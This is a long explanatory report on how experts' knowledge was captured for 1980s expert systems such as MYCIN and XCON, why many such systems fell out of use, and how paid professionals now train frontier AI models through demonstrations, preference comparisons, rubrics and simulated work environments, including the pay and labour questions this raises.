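Paul Compton and his colleagues in Sydney met a related problem while maintaining a program that interpreted thyroid tests. They concluded that experts justify their conclusions instead of reporting how they reached them, and that the justification changes with the alternative they have in mind. A doctor may cite one test result to rule out disease A and a different result to rule out disease B in the same patient. Both reasons are true, but a rule that contains only one of them will give wrong conclusions for other patients.

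Compton's answer was a method called ripple-down rules. When a rule gives a wrong conclusion, the expert names a feature that distinguishes the current case from the earlier one that led to the rule. The program stores the correction as an exception to that rule, so it applies only where the same mistake would otherwise occur. The expert never has to state a general method. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* (1996) lists ripple-down rules among several tools that might cope with context-dependent knowledge, but adds that the field still needed an experiment to test how well they did.

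The third source is the if-then form. William Clancey found the best-known example when he tried to use MYCIN's rules for teaching. One rule about meningitis required that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. Nothing happens to the disease at 17, though a student might reasonably have wondered what does. The program checked a rule's conditions in order, and its writers had put age first so that the program would not ask whether a small child was an alcoholic.

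Another MYCIN rule advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug can stain growing teeth, which a physician would accept if nothing else could save the child's life. The rule includes the prohibition but not the reason, so it doesn't help a reader decide when to break it. MYCIN's physicians knew the reason and would have explained it to anyone who asked, but the rule format only had room for conditions and conclusions.

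Some rules were added because the software's format required a complete set, not because of anything a tester had said about the job. At the telephone company, the knowledge engineer and the programming consultant wrote a few rules at a time, then worked backwards to check that the program could establish every condition. Where it could not, they added a rule, and a technician checked the results.

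Relying on one expert can make a minority opinion look like the field's opinion. The law professor in the negligence project was one of only a few people who defended a "deep structure" interpretation of that area of law. His program looked for precedents, and which earlier cases count as similar to a new one depends on the theory used. One lawyer might compare a railway accident with other transport cases, and another with cases in which a rescuer was hurt. Users of the program saw only the precedents that fit the professor's scheme.

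Users would have had trouble noticing that the questions were based on a contested theory, because they looked neutral. The professor and his engineer deliberately kept legal philosophy and anything open to dispute off the screen, and asked only concrete questions about the activity, the damage and the people involved. This was sensible, since practising lawyers wanted cases and had little interest in theory.

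The engineer reduced the problem somewhat. He had practised law for ten years, thought it naive to interpret a case in only one way, and tested the scheme against actual and invented cases. But he also changed the record himself. He suggested new categories, such as damage from radioactivity, and over the Christmas holidays he drew the diagram that became the system's basic structure. The professor approved the diagram, but by then it would have been hard to separate his knowledge from the engineer's.

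Consulting several experts also distorts the knowledge recorded, because someone has to settle their disagreements. A little over half of the telephone company's sites used one type of testing equipment, and the rest used an older type or none, so the five experts concentrated on what all the sites had in common, such as the 14 types of fault. When they argued over how to diagnose a fault, they either reached an agreement or the chief expert promised to write to someone else in the company. The revised manual described what the five accepted as the best way to do the job. That may have been an improvement, but it was a proposal for how people should work, and possibly none of the five had ever worked exactly that way.

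The wastewater engineer kept his three operators apart and asked the chief expert to settle their differences. This stopped a loud operator from drowning out a quiet one. If the operators disagreed because their plants differed, the system had to allow for every version, so some local knowledge survived. But the chief expert was a plant designer, and the engineer remarked that a good operator can correct many of a designer's mistakes. A designer may not be the best person to judge the tricks that operators use to work around design faults.

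### What a threatened expert could do with them

None of the experts in these examples had an obvious reason to mislead anyone, but an expert who feared for his job could use each distortion to his advantage, usually without lying.

| Source of distortion | What a threatened expert could gain | A check that does not depend on his frankness |
|---|---|---|
| Official or textbook method | An answer that sounds complete and that nobody can call false | Watch him handle real cases |
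| Reasons supplied afterwards | A respectable reason in place of the one he relies on | See whether his reasons predict his next decisions |
| If-then form | An excuse to answer only the question asked, without exceptions | Run the rules on unusual past cases |
| Reliance on one expert | Nobody to contradict him | Consult someone from another site or school of thought |
| Disagreement among several | A case that the work varies too much for any rule | Record the circumstances in which each method works |

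An expert facing displacement should find the official method the most appealing one to describe. He reveals nothing new, since the company already owns the manual, and he can defend every word of it. Workers in other trades have long used the gaps in such documents to protest. When they "work to rule", they follow the official procedures exactly, and the job slows down or stops because it normally depends on things the procedures don't cover. An expert who recites the manual to a knowledge engineer similarly leaves those things out.

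The expert also gains from being the only source, though it is usually the company that chooses to rely on one expert, to save money or because it has only one specialist. The remaining distortions depend less on his motives. A guarantee of employment would not have stopped people from unknowingly giving mistaken reasons, or made MYCIN's age condition less puzzling to students.

Collins later drew a similar distinction when writing about physicists. Western laboratories had failed for about twenty years to repeat a Russian team's measurements on sapphire, and in 2001 he listed several reasons why knowledge might not pass between such groups. One was concealment. Another was what he called mismatched salience, where the first scientist does not realise that the second needs to be told something, and the second does not know enough to ask.

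The pattern of omissions may help show whether an expert left things out because they seemed obvious or because he was protecting his position. An expert who overlooks the obvious should leave gaps in the dull parts of the job as well as the valuable ones. A protective expert has reason to explain the dull parts fully and stay vague about the problems colleagues need his help with. This is weak evidence, because even a willing expert finds the hardest problems the most difficult to explain. The evidence that he is withholding knowledge is stronger if he explains those same problems well to an apprentice he trusts.

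## Why most expert systems fell out of use

Most of the early commercial expert systems that companies gave up on had worked, so guarded experts and badly designed interviews don't fully explain why companies abandoned them. Problems with elicitation probably did the most harm after a system was built, because the company had to keep getting knowledge from people for as long as it used the program.

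*Application of Expert Systems in the Sciences* (Durkin, 1990) repeated an estimate that more than two thirds of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, had expert system projects under development. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) reproduced a 1985 forecast that the whole AI market would reach about $4.2 billion in 1990, with less than a fifth of that coming from expert systems. The real market was about a tenth of the predicted size. According to *Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988), the four young American software companies that had led the business all lost money and cut staff in 1987–88.

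The vendors' troubles and the disuse of the systems were separate events. A bank could keep running a program for years after its vendor failed, or drop it while the vendor prospered.

### XCON from 250 rules to 6,200

Digital let customers choose the parts of their computers, so nearly every order was different. A typical VAX-11 system had about 90 components. Employees called technical editors checked that the parts would work together, added missing ones and drew an assembly plan for the technicians. Digital had tried and failed several times to write a conventional program for this work. The expert system XCON succeeded, and its builders left good records of how it grew.

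| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype that could handle simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Extended after experts reviewed its mistakes |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten to remove redundant rules |
| December 1980 | 850 | In use at all Digital's US assembly plants |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Handling every VAX-11 model made in the United States |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing each year |

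The early figures come from *The Formative Years*, a 1981 account by McDermott, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who wrote the program. He guessed that his prototype had half the knowledge it needed, but it had only a third. Ordinary orders took 250 rules, and special situations took another 500. Experts supplied most of these by looking at a faulty configuration and explaining what was wrong, and one mistake usually reminded them of several related rules. They also swore that they had told him everything relevant to two parts of the task. They had not, though McDermott did not suggest that they meant to mislead him.

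In late 1979 six experts checked the program's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. People at Digital then expected it to soon get at least 90 percent of orders right. But between May and December 1980, the plants filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong component data, errors in the order as typed, and complaints about correct configurations. Wrong or missing rules therefore affected roughly 16 percent of orders, and the other reports had nothing to do with what the experts had said about configuring computers.

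XCON gained about 350 rules in the second half of 1980, but only about 100 of them filled gaps that the reports had exposed. The other 250 let it do things nobody had originally asked for. For example, the plants wanted to start assembling incomplete orders while they asked the customer about the missing parts, but XCON always added the parts itself. Perfect interviews in 1979 would not have prevented most of this growth.

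Digital assigned 12 people to look after the program. Five of them maintained the rules, and each needed about three months to learn the programming language. Polit, who worked at Digital, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that upkeep was probably the largest cost of an expert system. The company later trained maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) counted 6,200 rules in Digital's XCON. About half of them were changing each year, or roughly 12 every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital had designed a new rule language for its successor.

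XCON was apparently still worth maintaining. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a lecture page, gives an estimated saving of $25 million a year and 80,000 orders by 1986. Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum meeting that upkeep cost Digital $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars. The page does not explain how the saving was calculated, but upkeep alone would cancel it out only if the estimate were more than nine times too high. Few companies had enough orders to spread such a cost over.

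### What became of the first commercial systems

The best evidence on ordinary systems comes from Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (1995). Gill used a telephone survey to find out what had happened to an important subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992, about a third were still thriving, and most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned.

Many expert systems were short-lived for reasons other than technical or economic failure. The most significant seemed to be that users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the project had trouble moving from development to maintenance, or the organisation's priorities shifted. None of these is a failure to get knowledge out of an expert, although users may reject a program because its rules don't match their work.

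Gill's survey could not detect every failure of elicitation. If an expert refused to cooperate and the project collapsed, there was no application for the catalogue to list. The survey is therefore good evidence that elicitation problems were not why most of the abandoned finished systems fell out of use, but it provides little information about how many systems were never finished because of those problems.

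*Death of an expert system* (Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok, 2002) describes a program at Mary Kay Cosmetics that worked well but later fell out of use. It chose packaging that would not react with the product inside. Graduate students at the University of North Texas built it, and the company funded the production version with an $11,000 grant. One member of the packaging team had expected the program to need about 500 rules, but it needed just over 40.

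The program cut about four weeks from the packaging decision, and the company reported no design flaws in the products developed with it. The team stopped working out the packaging in meetings and met only to approve the program's recommendations. When the team needed new rules, nobody at the company knew how to add them. The director who had championed the program had left, and no one else would pay for help from the university, so the team went back to working out the packaging in meetings.

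The evidence comes largely from two interviews, but the case distinguishes problems of elicitation from problems of upkeep unusually well. The experts had supplied what they knew, and most of them were apparently still there to supply more, but the company had no one to turn their answers into rules. It could recover easily because it had kept the people who used to make the decision.

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use. A published record shows only that a system was running when someone wrote about it, so the survey is compatible with Gill's finding that most early systems had short lives.

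### The pioneers' explanations

The pioneers who met at the Computer History Museum in 2018 spent a session arguing about why their industry had declined. They were explaining why companies had failed, many of them their own, more than why particular programs fell out of use.

Feigenbaum offered the explanation most directly related to elicitation. In 1987 he had asked the head of Fujitsu's laboratories, an AI enthusiast, what message to take back to the United States. The answer was, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

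The surviving vendors' next move provided better evidence for this. Paul Harmon, who had edited a newsletter on the industry, said that several of them moved into "business rules", turning companies' existing rulebooks and manuals into programs. Banks and government agencies bought these programs, and Harmon had heard that Wells Fargo had 300 people working on such rules. He pointed out that written procedures are much easier to capture than what an expert might reveal in an interview. If similar software sold better once nobody had to question an expert, the questioning had probably been part of the problem.

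Denny Brown, formerly of Teknowledge, agreed that getting the knowledge was difficult, and said his company's successful projects had needed people with master's degrees in AI from Stanford. A shortage of good knowledge engineers would make knowledge hard to get even from eager experts, so the difficulty doesn't show that experts were unwilling. None of the pioneers gave experts' refusal to help as an explanation.

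Upkeep also involves experts, who have to supply the new knowledge. Harmon thought an unmaintained knowledge base would be out of date within a year or two, and XCON's costs support his view. Friedland objected that companies would keep paying to preserve a rare expert's knowledge.

Harmon mainly blamed weak demand. He argued that if companies had really wanted expert systems, demand would have surfaced within the following 30 years. Sellers of expensive workstation tools, mainframe software and cheap personal computer programs had also faded at about the same time, although their businesses were very different. Brad Allen of Inference recalled that the company took in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it began shipping, but said the buyers were early adopters with a lot of federal money behind them. After exploring the technology, they decided that it was too expensive or that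 they could do it themselves. Friedland and Lenat flatly rejected the idea that there had been no market.

Feigenbaum also blamed management. First-rate executives would not join a little-known field, and IntelliCorp went through five chief executives. This is the weakest explanation. The historian Thomas Haigh pointed out that the market for relational databases was so strong that someone would have become a billionaire even if Oracle's Larry Ellison had not. Poor executives can explain why particular firms failed, but not why no other firm replaced them. Neither weak demand nor bad management has anything to do with whether experts cooperated.

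The remaining explanation was that vendors sold tools when customers wanted solutions. "We were selling reasoning, not answers," Feigenbaum said. Lenat had seen customers switch off most features of Inference's main product because they did not understand them. By contrast, Brown described a complete application that Teknowledge helped build for General Motors' finance company, which lent money to car dealers. Only two people there could spot fraud or mismanagement in a dealer's books, and they could not keep up. Shortly before the program was ready for testing, a dealer's bankruptcy cost the company $8 million. When the team ran the program on the dealer's earlier accounts, it detected the trouble in records from about a year before the bankruptcy.

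Selling tools made elicitation worse in one respect. A customer who bought only the software had to find an expert, win that person's cooperation and train an interviewer without the vendor's help. The expert's willingness mattered as much as before, but the vendor could no longer observe it.

Some of the decline was a change of name. At a tutorial in the mid-1980s, engineers from Oracle told Feigenbaum that they could put the technique inside their own product. Gaines calls this the "Michie effect", after the AI researcher Donald Michie, who observed that people stop regarding a method as intelligent once they understand how it works. Expert system rules continued to run inside ordinary business software long after companies stopped advertising expert systems.

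### Upkeep after the first capture

To correct an expert system, someone has to notice a wrong answer, know the right one and write it as a rule. Programmers can write the rule, but the first two steps usually require someone who understands the work. At Digital, the technical editor who had configured VAX-11/780 systems became XCON's "supervisor" and checked every diagram before it went to the assemblers. XCON had taken over the editor's main task, and improving the program now depended partly on the editor's reports.

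This gives experts another chance to withhold knowledge, and a better-informed reason to do so. In the first interviews, an expert can only guess what the company will do with the system. A year later, he may have seen it replace a colleague. Withholding is also easier by then, because he can correct a faulty diagram by hand without filling in the form, rather than having to dodge an interviewer's question. XCON is not an example of this, since Digital's supervisors evidently did fill in the forms in large numbers. But a company that received few reports could not easily tell whether the program was working well or supervisors were not reporting its errors.

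An expert system can quickly become outdated if nobody supplies corrections. Suppose half of a program's rules, chosen at random, need changing each year, as about half did at Digital. Without those changes, half the rules would be current after one year, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. Real decay would probably be slower, because some rules change repeatedly while others never do, and some changes only tidy up the program. Even so, a single outdated rule can cause a configuration that depends on dozens of rules to fail.

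An expert system at the drug company Eli Lilly still relied on its expert after it was in use. Gaines quotes an account by the company's engineers of a program that monitored fermentation tanks and reached the same conclusions as a specialist named Phil. It freed 40 hours of his time a month, and colleagues called it "Phil in a box". When it found a problem or was unsure about a tank, it paged Phil or an assistant. Phil took early retirement in 1993, as did many of the plant's other experienced fermentation staff. The engineers still regarded the system as a success in 2000, but the pages Phil used to answer had to go to someone else.

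An employer may also have to pay to get the knowledge back. Friedland told the Computer History Museum meeting about a master sergeant at Travis Air Force Base who retired after 40 years. The Air Force immediately rehired him as a consultant, for much more than his old salary, because cargo plane scheduling would have fallen by half without him. No expert system had replaced him, but his case shows how much bargaining power an expert can have after leaving.

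Companies faced a choice between experts who were retiring and experts who were staying. Retiring experts had little reason to hold back, but they would soon be unavailable to correct the rules. Those who were staying could correct the rules for years, but they had more reason to be careful about what they said. Many of the best-known projects began with a retirement, which made it easier to get a good first set of rules but harder to maintain it.

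### Knowledge management and learning from examples

In the 1990s many companies tried to preserve what their employees knew without building expert systems, a practice that became known as knowledge management. Its methods included searchable collections of documents and groups in which people who did similar work exchanged advice. Reid Smith, who had worked on the Dipmeter Advisor and later ran knowledge management at Schlumberger, said in 2018 that specialised knowledge management software had not caught on there and that passing knowledge directly from person to person had worked better. Direct exchange also meant that someone who knew the current answer was still available to give it.

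Colleagues can also hold knowledge back from one another, and researchers studied this much more directly than anyone had studied it in expert systems. In *Knowledge hiding in organizations* (2012), Connelly, Zweig and colleagues defined knowledge hiding as deliberately withholding or concealing something another person has asked for. They found that distrust predicted all three forms of it: giving a vague or misleading answer, pretending not to know, and offering a reason for not telling, such as a confidentiality rule.

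This definition of hiding knowledge is narrower than withholding because it requires a request. An expert who knows an exception but doesn't mention it because nobody asks is not hiding knowledge in this sense. The researchers relied heavily on employees' accounts of their own behaviour, which gave them admissions of intent that knowledge engineers lacked. But people probably under-report such behaviour, and a questionnaire cannot show which facts they kept back or what effect the omissions had.

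Hiding knowledge from colleagues can also harm the person who does it. In *What Goes Around Comes Around*, Černe and colleagues (2014) studied 240 employees in 34 groups and found that those who hid more knowledge were less creative. An experiment with 132 students supported their explanation that colleagues become distrustful and stop sharing in return. Experts have much less knowledge to lose in return when they hide theirs from a program, or from a knowledge engineer who visits for a few months, so the research is a poor guide to how often experts hid knowledge from expert systems. Distrust may matter even more where the expert gets nothing back.

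The other path was machine learning from recorded cases, as in the soybean study. According to Gaines, by 2000 scientists were studying which chemicals cause cancer with programs that infer rules, and modeling ecological and climate data with neural networks. Where enough cases existed, experts no longer had to state their rules or even know them.

Programs that learned from examples still depended on experts to supply the cases and keep them current. If Digital had trained a program on its technical editors' past configurations, it would still have needed people who understood each new component to produce new configurations. A company that dismissed those people could keep using their old records, but the records would not cover products introduced after they left.

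## How professionals train frontier models

The laboratories that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, also depend on paid professionals for new examples. By the time a laboratory hires a lawyer, its model has already learned from a vast amount of published text, including the textbooks and manuals that a knowledge engineer of the 1980s would have read first. The lawyer supplies what that text leaves out, such as which of a contract's 40 clauses matter to a particular client.

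Her knowledge can enter the model, or the software around it, in at least six ways. An invented contract makes them easier to compare. A company is about to buy payroll software for $100,000 a year. The supplier's draft limits its total liability for failures of any kind to one year's fees, so the company could recover only $100,000 if the supplier leaked every employee's bank details. The company's lawyer notices that this limit has no exception for data breaches and proposes a separate limit of $1 million for them.

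### One contract, six routes

The most direct way for professionals to train a model is to demonstrate their work. A lawyer, for example, writes the review of a draft contract that she would send to her client, including a new clause and a short explanation. The laboratory pairs her review with the contract, adds many similar pairs from other lawyers, and trains the model to predict each review, piece by piece, from its contract. The model then tends to write similar reviews for new contracts.

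The lawyer doesn't have to explain how she spotted the missing exception. But her review doesn't show the options she rejected, such as asking for no limit, which the supplier would refuse. Some projects therefore also ask contractors to write out each step of their reasoning as if it were the model's own. These explanations, like the geologist's description of Shap granite, may justify answers the contractors had already reached.

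For a preference comparison, the model writes two reviews of the same contract and the lawyer picks the better one. Suppose review A proposes the separate limit, and review B strikes out the supplier's limit altogether. She picks A because no supplier would sign B. The laboratory uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each review a score, r. The standard formula links the scores to the choices:

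P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73, a 73 percent chance that the lawyer picks A. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Training then adjusts the scores, with a larger correction when her choice was less likely. If she picks A, training widens the gap with a strength of 0.27 (1 − 0.73), and if she picks B, it narrows the gap with a strength of 0.73.

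Next, the model writes many reviews, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A limited number of choices can thus guide training on far more reviews than any lawyer could read. But the lawyer never recorded why she chose A, so only the pattern across many other choices can indicate whether lawyers prefer reviews like A for their realism or, say, their length.

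In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained a model using both examples written by about 40 contractors and the contractors' rankings of model outputs. This work led to ChatGPT. People preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. The contractors mostly judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, which seldom required a professional qualification.

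Professional work needs a stricter check. Laboratories can test code by running it, but they can't test a contract review that way, so they pay professionals to write rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for grading an output. The lawyer might give five points for noticing that the limit covers data breaches, three for proposing a high enough separate limit, and two for explaining the risk clearly. She might take off four for quoting a clause that isn't in the contract. A review that notices the problem and explains the risk clearly, but doesn't propose a separate limit, scores seven out of ten. Another model can then apply her rubric to thousands of attempts, and training favours those with high scores.

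Contractors often write the task, an ideal answer and the rubric together, which can take several hours. Some projects accept only tasks that the current model fails, so a lawyer, for example, must first find a contract that the model handles incorrectly. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) describes other contractors who use detailed rubrics to grade a model's attempts at tasks such as drafting a legal brief. They work for Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits experts to train AI.

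Writing a rubric requires explicit statements, as knowledge engineering did, but the criteria apply only to the finished review. MYCIN's rules had to lead the program to its conclusion one condition at a time, whereas a model trained with a rubric learns to produce a good review without being given the steps. The lawyer has to know that a good review would mention data breaches, but she doesn't have to know how she noticed the missing exception.

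Contract reviews also depend on information outside the contract. In a simulated work environment, the model practises in copies of office software, and professionals supply the contents. The lawyer might write the client's emails, last year's agreement and a message in which the supplier's salesperson promises to cover data breaches. The model has to find that promise, use it in the review and send the result to the right person. A rubric or an automatic check of the finished files then determines the score.

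Mercor has had teams of lawyers, consultants and bankers role-play a company and produce a hundred or more documents for one such environment. In 2026 it bought Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), by Mercor's chief executive. Laboratories want models that can use specific products, such as Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk for customer support and Cerner for health records (Palazzolo, *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’*). An environment can include the routine phone calls and checks that Forsythe's engineers overlooked, but only if its builders think of them.

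Recorded work comes from the lawyer's ordinary job. Her employer's software may log the review that an AI assistant drafted, the clause she changed and the version she sent. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) cites an April 2026 CNBC report that Meta was recording employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI agents to carry out tasks on a computer. It also cites a study of more than 5,000 customer support workers, whose employer introduced an assistant that had learned from successful workers' conversations. Productivity rose by 15 percent on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained most. This suggests that the assistant passed on some of what the best workers did, whether or not they could have explained it.

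The lawyer can also write an agent skill, a package of instructions and examples that lets an agent do a task in an established way. In it, she might tell the agent to ask for a data breach limit of ten times the annual fee, to accept five times if the supplier is insured, and to refer anything lower to her. The agent reads this text when it starts a review, without any change to the model. If the policy changes, she can edit the text in a minute.

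An agent skill is the closest of these routes to an expert system, but it can leave out much more. A professional can write "if the supplier is insured" without defining adequate insurance, because the model has learned a lot about insurance from other text. A capable model can now supply some of the unstated knowledge that Collins expected users to bring.

### Who recruits the experts and what they earn

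Expert contractors are paid by the task or hour to produce training data, usually outside the firms where they would normally practise. Laboratories find many of them through companies such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake AI. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists professionals going through layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) relayed reports that OpenAI was working with former investment bankers and with music students from the Juilliard School. Some contractors have therefore already left the job they are training the model to do, others still hold it, and the students had not yet started.

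Foody wrote in November 2026 that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and that more than five million experts in its network were "getting paid to train frontier AI models". But a company spokesperson had told Angelo that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80 percent of them in the United States. In January 2026 its website listed average pay of $86 an hour and total payments to experts of about $2 million a day. That would pay for about 23,000 hours of work a day, or between five and six hours a week for each of 30,000 people. Even if the payments had grown tenfold by November, five million people would have earned an average of $4 a day. The five million probably includes everyone who has signed up.

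Advertised pay varies widely. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relayed rates that Bloomberg had found: up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) described a Mercor listing that offered experienced financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour to audit how a model builds a portfolio, assesses a client's risk appetite and plans retirement withdrawals. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) puts the rate for specialised professionals at $100 an hour or more.

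Such rates are a poor guide to the whole market. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), which tracks the platforms' job boards, counted 4,968 open listings on 5 December, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour. Professional qualifications did not guarantee much more. In law, medicine and finance, the same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* found a median of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. A contractor who waits days for tasks earns much less per week than these advertised rates suggest.

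At Mercor, an AI system interviews applicants about their field, and staff review the result. Contractors may also have to pass a background check and install software that tracks their computer activity. Other contractors then review their finished tasks. The recruiters forbid contractors to use AI for the work, because a laboratory that hires a lawyer wants the lawyer's judgement rather than another model's output. These checks are better at establishing who did the work than at finding what is missing from it. An interview can show that an applicant knows contract law, but not whether she will put everything she knows into a rubric.

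Demand grew during 2026. Mercor was paying experts more than $1.5 million a day in late 2025, according to Slashdot's summary of press reports, *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, and about $2 million a day by January. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that the company's valuation doubled in the year to November, although it had lost Meta's business because of a data breach. PYMNTS reported that LinkedIn ranked data annotator as the fourth fastest-growing job in the United States, and that experts now made up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, a British platform.

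Mercor's range of customers also widened. Foody wrote that large technology companies, developers of open models and Fortune 500 companies were adopting what Mercor had built for the laboratories. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor hoped to win Chinese model developers as clients. AI tests still barely cover many occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that only 208 of 923 American occupations had a task with at least five questions in the AI tests it examined, though these included five of the seven legal occupations. Mercor sells such tests, so it has an interest in pointing out the gaps.

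It is much less clear how pay changed. In February, Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) drew attention to a few exceptional earners. Mercor's $86 average in January and the $50 median in December do not show that pay fell, because the first covers one company and the second covers adverts on 49 platforms. Pay certainly fell on some projects. In late 2025 Mercor ended a job labelling videos for Meta at $21 an hour, then invited thousands of the same people to do it for $16. But that work did not require professional expertise, and none of these figures shows how pay changed for one kind of expert over the year.

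Demand for one speciality can also end abruptly. A laboratory typically buys a batch of data, pauses to see whether its model has improved, and may then ask for something else. One linguist was displaced first from the work of training the model. He had been writing three or four rubrics a week for questions that the model couldn't answer, but by late 2025 he was lucky to find one such question a week, and the project ended.

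### How one correction becomes the firm's

Workers can contribute to a model through their current jobs, without applying to train one. Ekelhart and colleagues call it expertise capture when an organisation absorbs workers' knowledge and judgement into AI resources it controls. This has three elements: a worker contributes judgement, the contribution persists in some technical form, and the organisation still controls the result after the worker stops taking part. That technical form can be a saved prompt or a searchable collection of good answers, so nobody has to train a model.

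The main example is a customer support worker who replaces an AI assistant's answer with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The correction can then change in four ways.

| Kind of change | What happens to the correction | Whether the firm can still trace and remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Replicative | Software stores the original answer, the new one and the worker's name in a log | Usually, if the firm has a record of every copy |
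| Derivative | A quality team makes it an approved example, and software indexes it and pairs it with the rejected answer | Sometimes, but less easily once it merges with other material |
| Parametric | The firm uses the pair to train an adapter, a small add-on to the model | Only by deleting the whole adapter or retraining it |
| Propagative | The firm builds the adapter into a successor assistant | Rarely, because deleting the source may not affect the successor |

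The pair in this example is a preference comparison, like the lawyer's choice of review A. Here, though, the worker showed that the new answer is better than the old one in the course of helping a customer.

The payroll lawyer's position would also depend on the form her knowledge took. If she had written her negotiating limits into an agent skill, she and her employer could read the text, remove the client's name and agree on what she could take to her next job. She would have nothing comparable to take if the employer had trained an adapter on years of her corrections. She would still know how to review contracts, but she would lose the prompts and examples she had built up, while the firm kept using what it had learned from them. A promise to delete logs after 90 days would not help if the firm had already trained a model on them.

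Ekelhart and colleagues built this framework from published research on the separate steps, and they do not report a firm that took one worker's correction through all of them. A single correction would probably make little difference to an adapter trained on thousands, so the accumulated record matters more. They also recognise that the employer has a claim, because it paid for the work, provided the software and has to protect its clients' secrets.

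Their proposals would make it possible to divide the results, but would not settle who should get what. Software would record who contributed each item as it was created, store the transferable lesson apart from the client's details, and produce an inventory when the worker left. It is still unclear whether software can reliably separate the lessons from the details. European law helps only a little. The right to data portability covers personal data that someone has provided, but not what a system infers from it. The EU AI Act's record-keeping duties apply only to high-risk systems, and do not track individual workers' contributions.

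Logged corrections also make upkeep easier than it was for XCON, which depended on supervisors filing reports. When a worker corrects a logged assistant, the correction serves as the report. She could keep it from the firm only by working without the assistant, which is difficult if the rest of the office depends on it.

### What has changed since the 1980s

Contractors differ from the experts of the 1980s in more ways than incumbents do.

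| | Company project, 1980s | Contractor expert, 2026 | Incumbent with recorded work, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the knowledge | Often one leading expert | Many people, whom the recruiter can replace | Potentially everyone who uses the software |
| Main form of the knowledge | Stated rules, refined on cases | Demonstrations, choices, rubrics and simulated tasks | Corrections, finished work and agent skills |
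| Who pays | The expert's employer | A recruiter, with a customer's money | The employer, through ordinary salary |
| Who might displace the expert | The same employer | Often a company that had no part in the training | The same employer |
| Credit | Sometimes a named system or a paper | Little, since contracts restrict what people can say | Little, since the work is part of the job |

When a project relied on one expert, as Southern California Edison relied on Thomas Kelly, any rule the expert left out was usually missing from the system. If one contractor leaves the data breach exception out of a rubric, dozens of other lawyers may include it, and the recruiter can replace anyone who refuses to take part. Having many contributors helps less when they all overlook the same thing or have the same reason to keep quiet about it.

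They also help less with knowledge that only a few people have. Foody distinguishes between how a task gets done and how a specific company does it. Thousands of lawyers know that a liability limit may need an exception for data breaches. Perhaps three people at the payroll company know that its finance director will accept a lower limit from a supplier she trusts. Contractors can supply the general knowledge, but someone has to question or record the company's employees to learn its own practice. Mercor now builds tests around companies' actual workflows, so it increasingly needs both contractors and those companies' employees. An employee with rare local knowledge may be almost as hard to replace as Kelly was.

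The change from stated to demonstrated knowledge is only partial. The soybean program already learned from experts' decisions, and a rubric still requires an expert to put criteria into words. But laboratories can now collect far more decisions than was possible then, and in ordinary language instead of a fixed list of plant symptoms. This should help most with learning how experts weigh several signs against one another. It can't capture knowledge that is never entered into the software. If the lawyer agrees the final limit with the supplier by telephone, the log may contain the new figure but not the conversation that explains it.

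The biggest change in incentives is that the company training the model no longer decides whose job survives. American Express wanted its authorizers' judgement and also decided how many authorizers it needed. Today, a contract lawyer may work for a recruiter on behalf of a laboratory whose name she never learns. Years later, a company unknown to all of them may use the model and hire fewer lawyers. If she refuses the work, she loses the fee and probably does not protect her job, because another lawyer will do the work.

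This also removes the most obvious remedy for a fear of displacement, a job guarantee. An employer in the 1980s could offer its expert one, even if the expert had reason to doubt it. Neither Mercor nor a laboratory can guarantee a lawyer's job at someone else's firm, but they do offer much more money than most knowledge engineers did.

The separation can also hurt the contractors' regular employers. According to Slashdot, some contractors do this work while keeping their regular jobs, and Foody acknowledged in 2025 that the volume of material they submit could compromise trade secrets. A lawyer who trains a model in the evenings might use her firm's negotiating methods without copying any documents. The firm could lose part of its advantage over competitors without having agreed to it or been paid.

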